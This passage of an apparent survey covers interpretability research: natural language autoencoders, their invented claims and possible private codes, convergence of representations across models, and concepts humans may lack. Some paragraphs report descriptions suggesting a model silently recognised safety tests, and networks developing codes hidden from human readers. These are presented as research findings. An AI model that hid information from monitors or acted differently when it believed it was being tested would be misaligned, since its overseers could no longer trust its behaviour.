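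The Jacobian lens gives independent evidence for this kind of planning. In a couplet about a soldier marching into the night, the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the swap did more than make the model output "light".

The edit to the rabbit description might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. Their prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, steering with the difference produced more odd numbers. The effect is fragile. Small changes to the prompt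 altered the model's original behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through the public version of the model.

### Hidden codes and invented details

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code. For example, a description might read as ordinary English while the order of its points encodes numbers that no human reader would notice. In early experiments without the warm-up, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

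Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for less obvious codes by shuffling the points in finished descriptions, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow with further training. Shortening a description to a few sentences reduced the FVE much more, but shortening also removes ordinary information. The tests therefore give little sign of a private code in these NLAs, though the researchers think enough training might produce one.

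But the descriptions often include invented details. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and checking important claims by other means.

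The NLAs that the group released for openly available models very often invent details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split descriptions into single claims and had a language model compare them with the original text. For all four NLAs they tested, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave other names, including Kristopher Ellis. Even so, another model given only the descriptions could answer questions about the original texts' topic, grammar and similar properties with 79 to 86% accuracy.

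When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. The rate of unsupported claims stayed flat in the original study, but that study used different models and counted claims differently. An unsupported claim can still describe the activation correctly, because a model's state could include something the text never mentions, such as a rhyme the model is about to use. But the singer's names show that many of the errors can't be explained this way.

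### Picking out a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction may fail to correct such errors because it rewards a text for picking out an activation, whether or not the description is true. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim might be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second claim would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstruction away from the target.

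An intervention could distinguish these descriptions, because they imply different effects. Šekrst and Geld contrast NLAs with an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered Sacramento. If they had been wrong about the feature's role, the experiment could have shown it.

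The edited descriptions of rhymes and rewards did affect behaviour, but Šekrst and Geld argue that an edited word can lead the reconstructor to a different activation without correctly describing what that activation does. In the rhyme experiment, the evidence about the state's role came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 had recognised a safety test without saying so. Such descriptions appeared more often in tests than in normal use, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. This shows that some state tracks the difference, but that state could represent, for instance, how artificial the prompt sounds rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

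Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already advise users to treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and check them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are weakest in the cases that matter most to safety researchers, such as hidden goals, where nobody knows the true answer. They would separate claims that identify a state from claims about what it does, and mark claims of the second kind as untested until an intervention supports them. This rule seems sensible. Their argument shows that a high reconstruction score is not good evidence for claims about what a state does, but it does not show that those claims are usually false.

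### Tests of the criticism

Denamganaï (2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*) tested a related prediction on an NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the NLA's own description of an activation with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The reconstructor converted each description into an activation, and in all 320 comparisons the NLA's own description produced the one closer to the real activation.

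Next, another model made small changes to the original descriptions so that one, two or four claims became false. In one case, it changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The original descriptions beat the altered ones in 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With a single false claim, the rate was 60.2%, with a 95% interval from 47.1% to 72.8%, so it might be no better than chance.

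The reconstructor's error, measured as the angle between its reconstruction and the real activation, depended much more on a description's wording than on its truth. A single false claim increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. A description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Rewriting a description while keeping its meaning usually did little damage, so an unfamiliar writing style does not explain the poor results.

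The experiment depends on the NLA's original description being true, which is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B lacked support in the source text. If a claim was already false, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to do better with it than with another false claim, so errors in the original descriptions might explain some of the near-chance result. The test also covers only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, so it doesn't show how well NLAs describe plans or intentions.

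*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar weakness without assuming that the descriptions were true. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from an NLA for the same Qwen model. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test also missed many cases where the activation did contain the information. But paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect, while hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction. This suggests the reconstructor relies mostly on a description's general subject.

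Dingeto also found the private codes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for, though only in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. A fixed template generated each text, so the true details were known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor relied much less on this wording but still used the true claims, so the false wording seems to have been a convention between the original pair.

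### Attempts to repair the method

Flow-NLA, which Lek and colleagues propose, gives the verbalizer credit for information that ordinary reconstruction ignores. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description says only that it points along the east-west line. This rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and east and west average to zero, so it can do no better than before. For activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

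$$2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here $\mu$ is zero with or without the description, so the error is 2 in both cases and the useful description earns no reward.

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points halfway between north and east, a description saying only that the original points east or west is enough to identify it as east, so the description now reduces the error and earns a reward. Across Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness that ordinary training brings, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer writing faults. The descriptions still contained some invented claims, because the training rewards text that helps recover the activation, and false text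 can sometimes help.

Dingeto's repair changes the model under study instead of the NLA. During training, small linear readouts attached to the model have to recover chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts in an easily readable form. In the artificial texts, new NLAs then described the chosen facts almost perfectly and developed no private codes, while the model's predictions barely worsened.

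The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. New probes could reliably read the chosen content, but a new NLA stated it correctly only 44 to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without the extra training. The probes were more useful for checking the descriptions. A probe ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, up from 82% without the extra training. When Dingeto edited descriptions to include false claims that would barely lower the reconstruction score, the probe was still right 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

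This approach makes part of a model's code easier to read, but it does not translate the code the model would otherwise have learned. People must also choose in advance which facts the model should keep readable, so the approach cannot reveal a distinction they have no concept for.

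## Do different systems represent the world in the same way?

An internal code is easier to decode if researchers can guess what it represents. If separate systems develop similar representations because they deal with the same world, researchers can start from human concepts and look for their counterparts in the code. If their representations differ widely, human concepts may be a poor starting point. Most of the evidence comes from comparing artificial networks with each other, and some from comparing them with people.

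### Comparing codes that use different numbers

Different networks often have activations of different lengths. Even when the lengths match, the third number in one network has no particular connection with the third number in another. Researchers therefore give both systems the same items and compare how each system relates the items to one another. Suppose systems A and B each represent four things with two numbers:

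| Item | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (12, 0) |
| Dog | (5, 0) | (15, 4) |
| Car | (0, 10) | (4, 6) |
| Truck | (5, 10) | (7, 10) |

No item has the same numbers in both systems, but all the distances between items match. In both, the cat is 5 units from the dog, 10 from the car and about 11.2 from the truck. System B is system A after a rotation and a shift.

One common measure asks whether items have the same neighbours. If $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in system A, and $N_B(i)$ is the same for system B, then the neighbour overlap for $n$ items is

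$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$, systems A and B score a perfect 1, because in both systems the cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and truck.

Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the pairs at once. It first subtracts the average activation from each item's activation, then multiplies each pair of results together as a dot product. This gives a table $K$ for each system, and CKA measures how similar the two tables are:

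$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (K^B_{ij})^2}}.$$

Systems A and B also score 1 on this measure. Suppose system C is like system A, except that the vehicles are at a distance of 6 from the animals instead of 10. Every item keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap with system A is still 1, but CKA falls to 0.94.

Whether two systems represent the world in the same way depends on which differences we ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we cannot assess claims of convergence until we specify those differences. If we allow any linear transformation, almost any two systems can be made to match when each activation has more numbers than there are items to compare. If we require all distances to be identical, models with different sizes and training objectives will generally not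 match.

### Reasons to expect agreement

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. A container of gas has vastly many molecules, but its effects on distant objects depend mostly on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. If $X$ is the detailed state of one part of the world, $Y$ is the state of a distant part, and $f(X)$ is a short summary of $X$, then often

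$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

A system that needs to predict $Y$ can keep the summary and discard the rest. Wentworth conjectures that many kinds of mind will therefore learn the same summaries, and that most human concepts are such summaries.

The argument is plausible for quantities with widespread effects, but which summary is worth keeping also depends on what a system senses and needs to predict. For example, a bat that chooses its prey by wingbeat rate has a reason to track that rate, which people usually ignore. The hypothesis is also stronger than the claim that machines will share concepts with each other, because those concepts must also be ones that people have.

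*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and learn from more varied data and tasks. A photograph and its caption are different records of the same scene, so a model trained on images and a model trained on text might learn the same underlying structure.

To test this, they used 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same. More capable language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models, but the agreement was far from complete. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models on this set, or an average of between one and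 two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give an overlap of about 0.01.

There is also no consensus on what the networks are supposed to be converging on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, but says it does not follow that there is a single underlying reality.

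### Translating between text embeddings

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to use shared structure to translate between models. They studied text embeddings, lists of numbers that each summarise a passage so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. Their method, vec2vec, learns from a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another.

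This can work only if the two collections of embeddings have similar shapes. The four items in the earlier example would not be enough, because a rectangle fits onto itself in several ways, and the cat in one system could be matched with the truck in the other. A large, irregular collection may have only one good fit.

The method uses small networks to convert each model's embeddings into a common format, and from there into either model's code. Several conditions guide the training:

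- An embedding converted to the common format and back to its own code should return almost unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's code and back should also return almost unchanged.
- Passages that were close together or far apart before translation should remain so.
- Separate networks that try to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones should fail.

Jha and colleagues then translated new embeddings and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings came from the same passage. For text models built on different base networks, it did 82 to 100% of the time, while untranslated embeddings almost never matched. For models built on the same base network, the match rate was 99 to 100%, but it was about as high without translation, so these cases add little evidence that the translation works. The average cosine similarity between translated and real embeddings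 was 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

These are good results for a method with no paired examples, but training was unstable, and the researchers selected the best of several runs. All the training passages came from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, the accuracy of translation between models with different base networks fell to 1–60%. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, was right for 0–72% of passages.

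The translations kept some of the passages' meaning. For some pairs of models, another program could use the translated embeddings alone to recover information from as many as 80% of a sample of company emails. But this required tools for decoding the target model's embeddings. Without them, vec2vec would only turn one unfamiliar code into another. All the text models had learned from human writing, so the result does not show that systems with very different experience would have similar codes. Translating animal signals without a dictionary is a separate problem, because those signals are communication, not internal states.

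### Agreement that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can seem more similar even if their representations have nothing in common. If each activation contains many values and researchers compare only about a thousand items, the similarity measure CKA gives unrelated activations a score above zero. This chance similarity grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of values in each activation and $n$ is the number of items.

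Deeper networks have another advantage because researchers usually do not know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, while two with 40 layers each give 1,600.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and again find the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeat this hundreds of times and choose a threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. If $s$ is the real score and 1 is the maximum, the calibrated score is

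$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right).$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the large model no longer looks more similar to the vision model.

The researchers applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with the vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA that already corrects for some of the bias, the correlation fell from 0.65 to about zero. But for the overlap of ten nearest neighbours, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

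Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. All 204 pairs still agreed more than expected by chance on both global and local measures, but the evidence that global similarity increases with capability mostly disappeared.

Neighbour overlap survives calibration partly because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on the number of dimensions in the activations. The models' representations may also match better on neighbours than on distances. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA sensitive to exact distances between very close items, most pairs of models scored no better than chance. They do not explain why networks would converge on neighbours but not on the wider geometry.

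Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give one possible reason. In a simplified setting, they prove that two common training objectives can teach networks the same relations but different distances. If $D$ is the squared distance between two items in one network, the other network's squared distance approaches

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

where $t$ is a setting used in training. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 become about 0.19, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is the same, so every item keeps its neighbours, but larger distances shrink relative to smaller ones. This does not establish that large pretrained models differ for the same reason, and some of the paper's other predictions failed on trained networks outside its simplified settings.

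Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. The highest score on shuffled data tends to come from the pair of layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the pair that produced the highest real score. Subtracting a threshold based on one pair from a score based on another can hide or reverse a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When the researchers instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

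*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) looks for shared structure between these extremes. It compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest possible total length of links, and finds that models also converge globally by this measure. But every such tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The trees therefore add little evidence beyond the agreement about neighbours.

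### Coarse and fine distinctions

Even the agreement about neighbours may be only approximate. In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the other vehicles because the set contains nothing more similar. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to test whether the agreement holds when closer matches are available. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be another car photographed in the same pose, while the nearest in a language model might be a caption about the same make of car.

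With 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on such large sets, so the measure can still detect similarity there. When the researchers increased the number of neighbours to 1% of the set, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, which suggests that the original study and the Aristotelian revision both measured broad agreement about categories.

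Koepke and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each system and compares the rankings. They applied it to photographs with detailed captions. The agreement between vision and language models was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions in which the activations varied most, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the others. Each model ordered the items consistently along these added directions, so they were not just noise.

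Part of this gap could arise because captions leave out some of what a picture shows. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to around 100 to 250 words. More capable language models did not close the gap either. Earlier models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge tended to agree more with vision models, but recent models no longer followed this trend. The trend partly continued for scores on ordinary language prediction.

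The results suggest that human categories are a reasonable first guess when decoding such models, at least for broad distinctions like animals and vehicles. They give much less reason to expect models to make the same fine distinctions as people within each category.

### Comparing people with models

Researchers can compare people and models directly with an odd-one-out task. Participants see three objects, such as a hammer, a saw and a banana, and choose the one least like the others. Researchers then use a statistical method to look for a small set of dimensions that would explain many of these choices, such as how animal-like or food-like an object is.

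In a study published in 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave this task to language models and to models that also process images. The dimensions behind the models' choices were mostly easy to interpret and similar to those found in people, but not identical. Models can therefore organise familiar objects much as people do, but they may have learned to do so from the enormous amounts of human writing they were trained on. Similar choices also do not prove that the internal states are similar. Koepke and colleagues cite research in which systems functioned alike although their representations did not match.

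In another 2025 study, Florian Mahner and colleagues examined internal states more directly by deriving an image-recognition network's odd-one-out choices from its activations. They then looked for the dimensions behind those choices. Both people and the network used visual properties, such as shape and colour, and properties related to meaning, but the network relied mainly on visual properties, while people relied more on meaning. Two systems can therefore often choose the same odd one out for different reasons.

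Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models compress information into categories. Grouping robins and penguins together as birds saves effort but loses the differences between them. The models' groupings broadly matched human categories, but the models were poor at reproducing finer judgements, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the study's statistical measure, the models compressed more efficiently, while human categories retained more detail. That detail may be useful to people in ways the measure did not include.

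The match can also vary between layers of a single model. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. They trained probes on positions that experts had labelled. The probes detected the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 their accuracy was usually 50 to 65%.

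Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards alien representations. But the later layers might drop information once it has helped to choose a move, or store it in a form the probes cannot read, so failing to find human concepts there does not show that the layers use non-human ones. The probes also did worse on positions from chess games with randomised starting arrangements, which suggests that some of their success depended on familiar patterns rather than the general concepts.

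### Why agreement does not guarantee understanding

Even if two networks have the same representations, people could still fail to understand them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two independently trained systems could converge on the same xeno-representation. This convergence would be evidence that the representation is not an accident of one training run, but it would not show what the representation stands for.

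Different image classifiers probably use some of the same patterns, including ones that people do not notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT made tiny changes to photographs so that a trained network misclassified them. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that the network classified it as a cat, though it still looked like a dog to people. They then labelled the photograph "cat". A new network trained on these relabelled pictures classified unaltered photographs well above chance. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify real cats, and that both networks could use.

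People can locate and manipulate these patterns but cannot easily see or describe them. Researchers may still come to understand them by finding a good description, as they did for the electric fish's combination of amplitude and phase. But the patterns do show that networks can agree with each other while using something very different from what people ordinarily perceive.

The networks might also agree because they have learned the same spurious correlation. If photographs of cows usually include grass, two models could group them together because of the grass. A comparison of neighbours would show agreement, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that both models represent cows. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that convergence cannot by itself distinguish a genuine representation from a spurious correlation, and recommends studying how systems use their states in tasks. Researchers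 could show the models cows on a beach, for example, or change the relevant activations to see which answers depend on them.

The most serious problem with using convergence to predict how well humans can understand a system is that nearly all the systems learned from data people produced. Language models learn from sentences that divide the world into human categories. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, often with labels or captions that people wrote. When such models agree with each other and with us, we cannot easily tell how much of the agreement comes from the world and how much from the people who described it.

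### Learning without human examples

Systems that learn without human examples could help separate these explanations. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, though people still supplied the rules and the goal. A stronger test would use networks that learn from raw measurements of magnetic or electric fields, without labels or human selection of interesting events.

If several such networks, with different designs and goals, developed recognisable counterparts of human concepts, shared text could not explain the similarity. This would support the natural abstraction hypothesis and give researchers more reason to start with human concepts when they study an unfamiliar code. If the networks instead shared a code that did not match human concepts, whatever researchers learned about one network might still apply to the others, but human concepts would help less in working out the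 code.

World models are networks that predict how actions change an environment, and they can learn from sensory data instead of text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in these models as largely unexplored.

Animal brains also developed without human text, yet fly brains encode heading and rat brains encode location, both quantities that people recognise. This is good evidence that some human concepts have counterparts in other minds, at least among animals that have to navigate the same physical world. But researchers were looking for those quantities, so their successes are a biased sample of what such minds represent.

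## Do AI systems use concepts that humans lack, and can people learn them?

If researchers mostly find the quantities they look for, they may be missing distinctions that AI systems use but nobody has thought to look for. Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to search language models for xeno-representations, which are distinctions that humans have no adequate concept for. Their definition leaves open whether nobody has formed the concept yet or nobody could.

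The electric fish illustrates the difference between a concept people lack and one they could never acquire. Before physicists described waves in terms of amplitude and phase, nobody could have stated which combination of the two the fish uses to detect that its neighbour's frequency is higher. People lacked the concept but were able to acquire it. Researchers can work on missing concepts of this kind, but a concept that people could never acquire would limit what research can achieve.

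A representation can be new to people without being alien to them. People can understand what a mermaid is without having seen one, because they know what a woman is, what a fish is and how the parts fit together. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which a single feature in a model becomes active for a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers all four, but the model might group them by a more precise concept, which includes some violated expectations and excludes others for reasons that people cannot state.

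### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues support their proposal with an argument about how many distinctions are possible. They treat any division of a network's possible internal states into two groups as a property, whether it follows a rule such as "the third number is above 2" or no pattern at all. People can communicate only by finite descriptions, which include formulas and computer programs. These descriptions are countable, which means that one could put them all in a single list, starting with the shortest.

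If a network had infinitely many possible states, its properties would not fit into any list. Georg Cantor's method shows why. Let $D_1, D_2, \ldots$ be the properties that the descriptions pick out, and let $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ be a list of different states. Now define a new property $P$ by the rule

$$z_n \in P \iff z_n \notin D_n.$$

$P$ differs from the property $D_1$ picks out in the case of $z_1$, from the property $D_2$ picks out in the case of $z_2$, and so on, so no description in the list picks out $P$. The rule is not a finite description of $P$ in the original language, because it relies on a complete account of which description picks out which property, and that language cannot express such an account.

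A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has finitely many states and properties. A tiny network whose state consists of ten numbers, each 0 or 1, has 1,024 states and $2^{1024}$ properties, or about $10^{308}$. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are only about $10^{300}$ descriptions of up to 150 characters, enough for fewer than one property in 100 million. But anyone could specify any property by writing "yes" or "no" for each of the 1,024 states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in a finite network is between short descriptions and very long ones.

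The argument shows little about which distinctions models use. Almost all of the properties it counts are arbitrary divisions that play no role in any computation. The same reasoning proves that most sets of whole numbers have no finite description, but that doesn't imply that pocket calculators use such sets. A trained network's parameters and program are a finite description of everything it computes. Researchers can therefore, in principle, specify any distinction the network uses by referring to the computation, for example as "the states that make this neuron's output positive". They may not know what the distinction means, but it is not one of the indescribable properties that Cantor's method produces.

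The argument also does not depend on anything about human minds, since it applies to any being that uses finite descriptions. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether models have xeno-representations. They also cite theorems showing that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, whether or not people find those functions meaningful. These theorems remove one reason to think xeno-representations are impossible, but they are not evidence that any trained model has one.

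### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

Researchers nearly always report finding familiar concepts in networks, such as sentiment, refusal or location, although networks may be able to represent many others. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to a question attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, about why people had seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. They suspect that the methods mostly find what people can already name. Probes start from human labels, and so do several other methods. Network Dissection compares parts of an image-recognition network with a fixed list of visual concepts, such as objects, textures and colours. To find a "persona vector" in a language model, researchers start from an ordinary description of a character trait. Even sparse autoencoders are often judged by whether people can name the resulting features.

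The familiar concepts are therefore not a fair sample of what models represent. But language models learn mostly from human writing, so even an unbiased search would probably find many familiar concepts. A feature that nobody can name might be a xeno-representation, an ordinary concept that nobody has recognised, or an artefact of the tool, and it is hard to tell which. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoder features matched interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on what the model computed. Unnamed features could have equally little effect.

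### What a candidate would have to show

Pierucci and colleagues propose to start from states that affect the model and postpone the question of what they mean. A candidate xeno-representation would have to meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the same structure reliably across a defined range of inputs.
- Changing it has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
- The available methods of interpretation give weak or inconsistent accounts of it, although the structure itself stays stable.

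The second condition requires careful controls. Almost any large change to an activation will disrupt a model, so researchers should compare a candidate's effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. They should also find candidates on one set of data and test them on another, because a search through thousands of features and effects will turn up some striking pairs by chance.

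The effect may look pointless to people. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a state that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to both contain the letter "a". This would be strange for a model to track, but people could describe it completely once they noticed it, so it would not be a xeno-representation.

Pierucci and colleagues report no candidate that has met all three conditions. They sketch several hypothetical types, such as a "latent attractor" that would draw the internal states for unrelated inputs towards the same region.

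Even a state that met the conditions might have an ordinary meaning. Networks that multiply modulo a prime would arguably have met the third condition until researchers thought of analysing the exponents. So would Claude's line-break features, until researchers tested them on artificial texts. The conditions can identify states that are worth studying because current methods fail to interpret them, but they cannot show that no human concept fits those states.

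### Whether an untranslatable concept makes sense

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of completely alien concepts makes no sense. He associated having a conceptual scheme with having a language, so two schemes would differ only if people could not translate one language into the other. But if people cannot translate a set of noises, it is unclear what could show that the noises are a language at all, with sentences that are largely true. Davidson held that we cannot understand truth independently of translation. For example, an English speaker can explain what it takes for "Schnee ist weiss" to be true by saying that snow must be white, but could not give this explanation without a translation.

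Davidson also doubted that we could make clear sense of partial differences between conceptual schemes. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a slightly different place on each. Your companion may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. To decide which, you have to assume that you both agree about most other things. On this view, we can identify differences in concepts only against a background of shared beliefs, and no sharp line separates them from differences of opinion.

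Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose mental age is permanently nine. They could not grasp some things adults understand, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Humans could be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind.

Davidson's argument also does not apply directly to representations, because it concerns languages and their speakers' beliefs. Researchers can show, without translating anything, that a model's internal state carries information and that the model uses it. The argument therefore does not rule out states that people cannot interpret.

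Suppose researchers knew exactly which inputs activate an internal state and everything it does as a result. Anyone who claimed that the state still had a hidden meaning would have to say what the researchers were missing. For a bat, Nagel could answer that they were missing what the bat's experience is like. It is hard to think of a comparable answer for a system that feels nothing.

### Building new concepts from old ones

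People can often learn a concept they lack by combining ones they already have. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, gives the example of the Dutch word "gezellig", which has no English equivalent. English speakers can get an idea of it from "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". Mathematics lets people build concepts through many more steps. Someone who knows only multiplication and remainders can follow an explanation of a network that multiplies by adding exponents that wrap around like the hours on a clock, even though no everyday word describes what the network does.

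The main difficulty with this method is that it can require a long list of answers. A concept is useful because it lets people deal with new cases without consulting such a list. Someone who memorised the 1,024 answers that define an arbitrary property of the ten-number network would still not know how to extend that property to a network with eleven numbers.

A large model might use a distinction whose shortest accurate description has thousands of conditions. People could write that description down and run it on a computer, but they could not use it in their own thinking. This seems the most plausible way for a xeno-representation to exist, since it requires no meaning beyond the information an internal state carries and the effects that state has in the model. People could still partly understand such a distinction through a shorter description, which might cover most cases and get the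 rest wrong.

### Image patterns that people overlook

Image classifiers provide some of the nearest evidence for distinctions of this kind. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues explained how a network could learn about real cats from altered pictures of dogs by distinguishing two kinds of useful feature. For a task with two categories, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f(x)$ of a picture $x$ is useful if

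$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0,$$

that is, if its sign tends to agree with the label. The feature is robustly useful if this remains true after the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying images, but a slight change to an image can destroy it. The shape of a cat's ears would survive a slight change in the brightness of each pixel, for example, but a very faint texture might not. If that texture is common in photographs of cats, using it would help a network recognize them.

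Non-robust features come close to meeting the conditions for a xeno-representation. Different networks can use them, changing them changes how a network classifies a picture, and people usually cannot say what they are. But Ilyas and colleagues showed only that the pictures contain such patterns, and did not isolate the internal state that represents each one.

Later studies make the patterns seem less alien. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained without labels, such as those that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They concluded that these features are more like shortcuts for one type of training than generally useful information about the world.

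Also in 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether such changes affect people. They showed participants pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when neither showed a cat. Participants chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, although the changes were barely visible. Human vision is therefore sensitive to at least some of the changes that mislead networks, so people may overlook these patterns without being entirely unable to perceive them.

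### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

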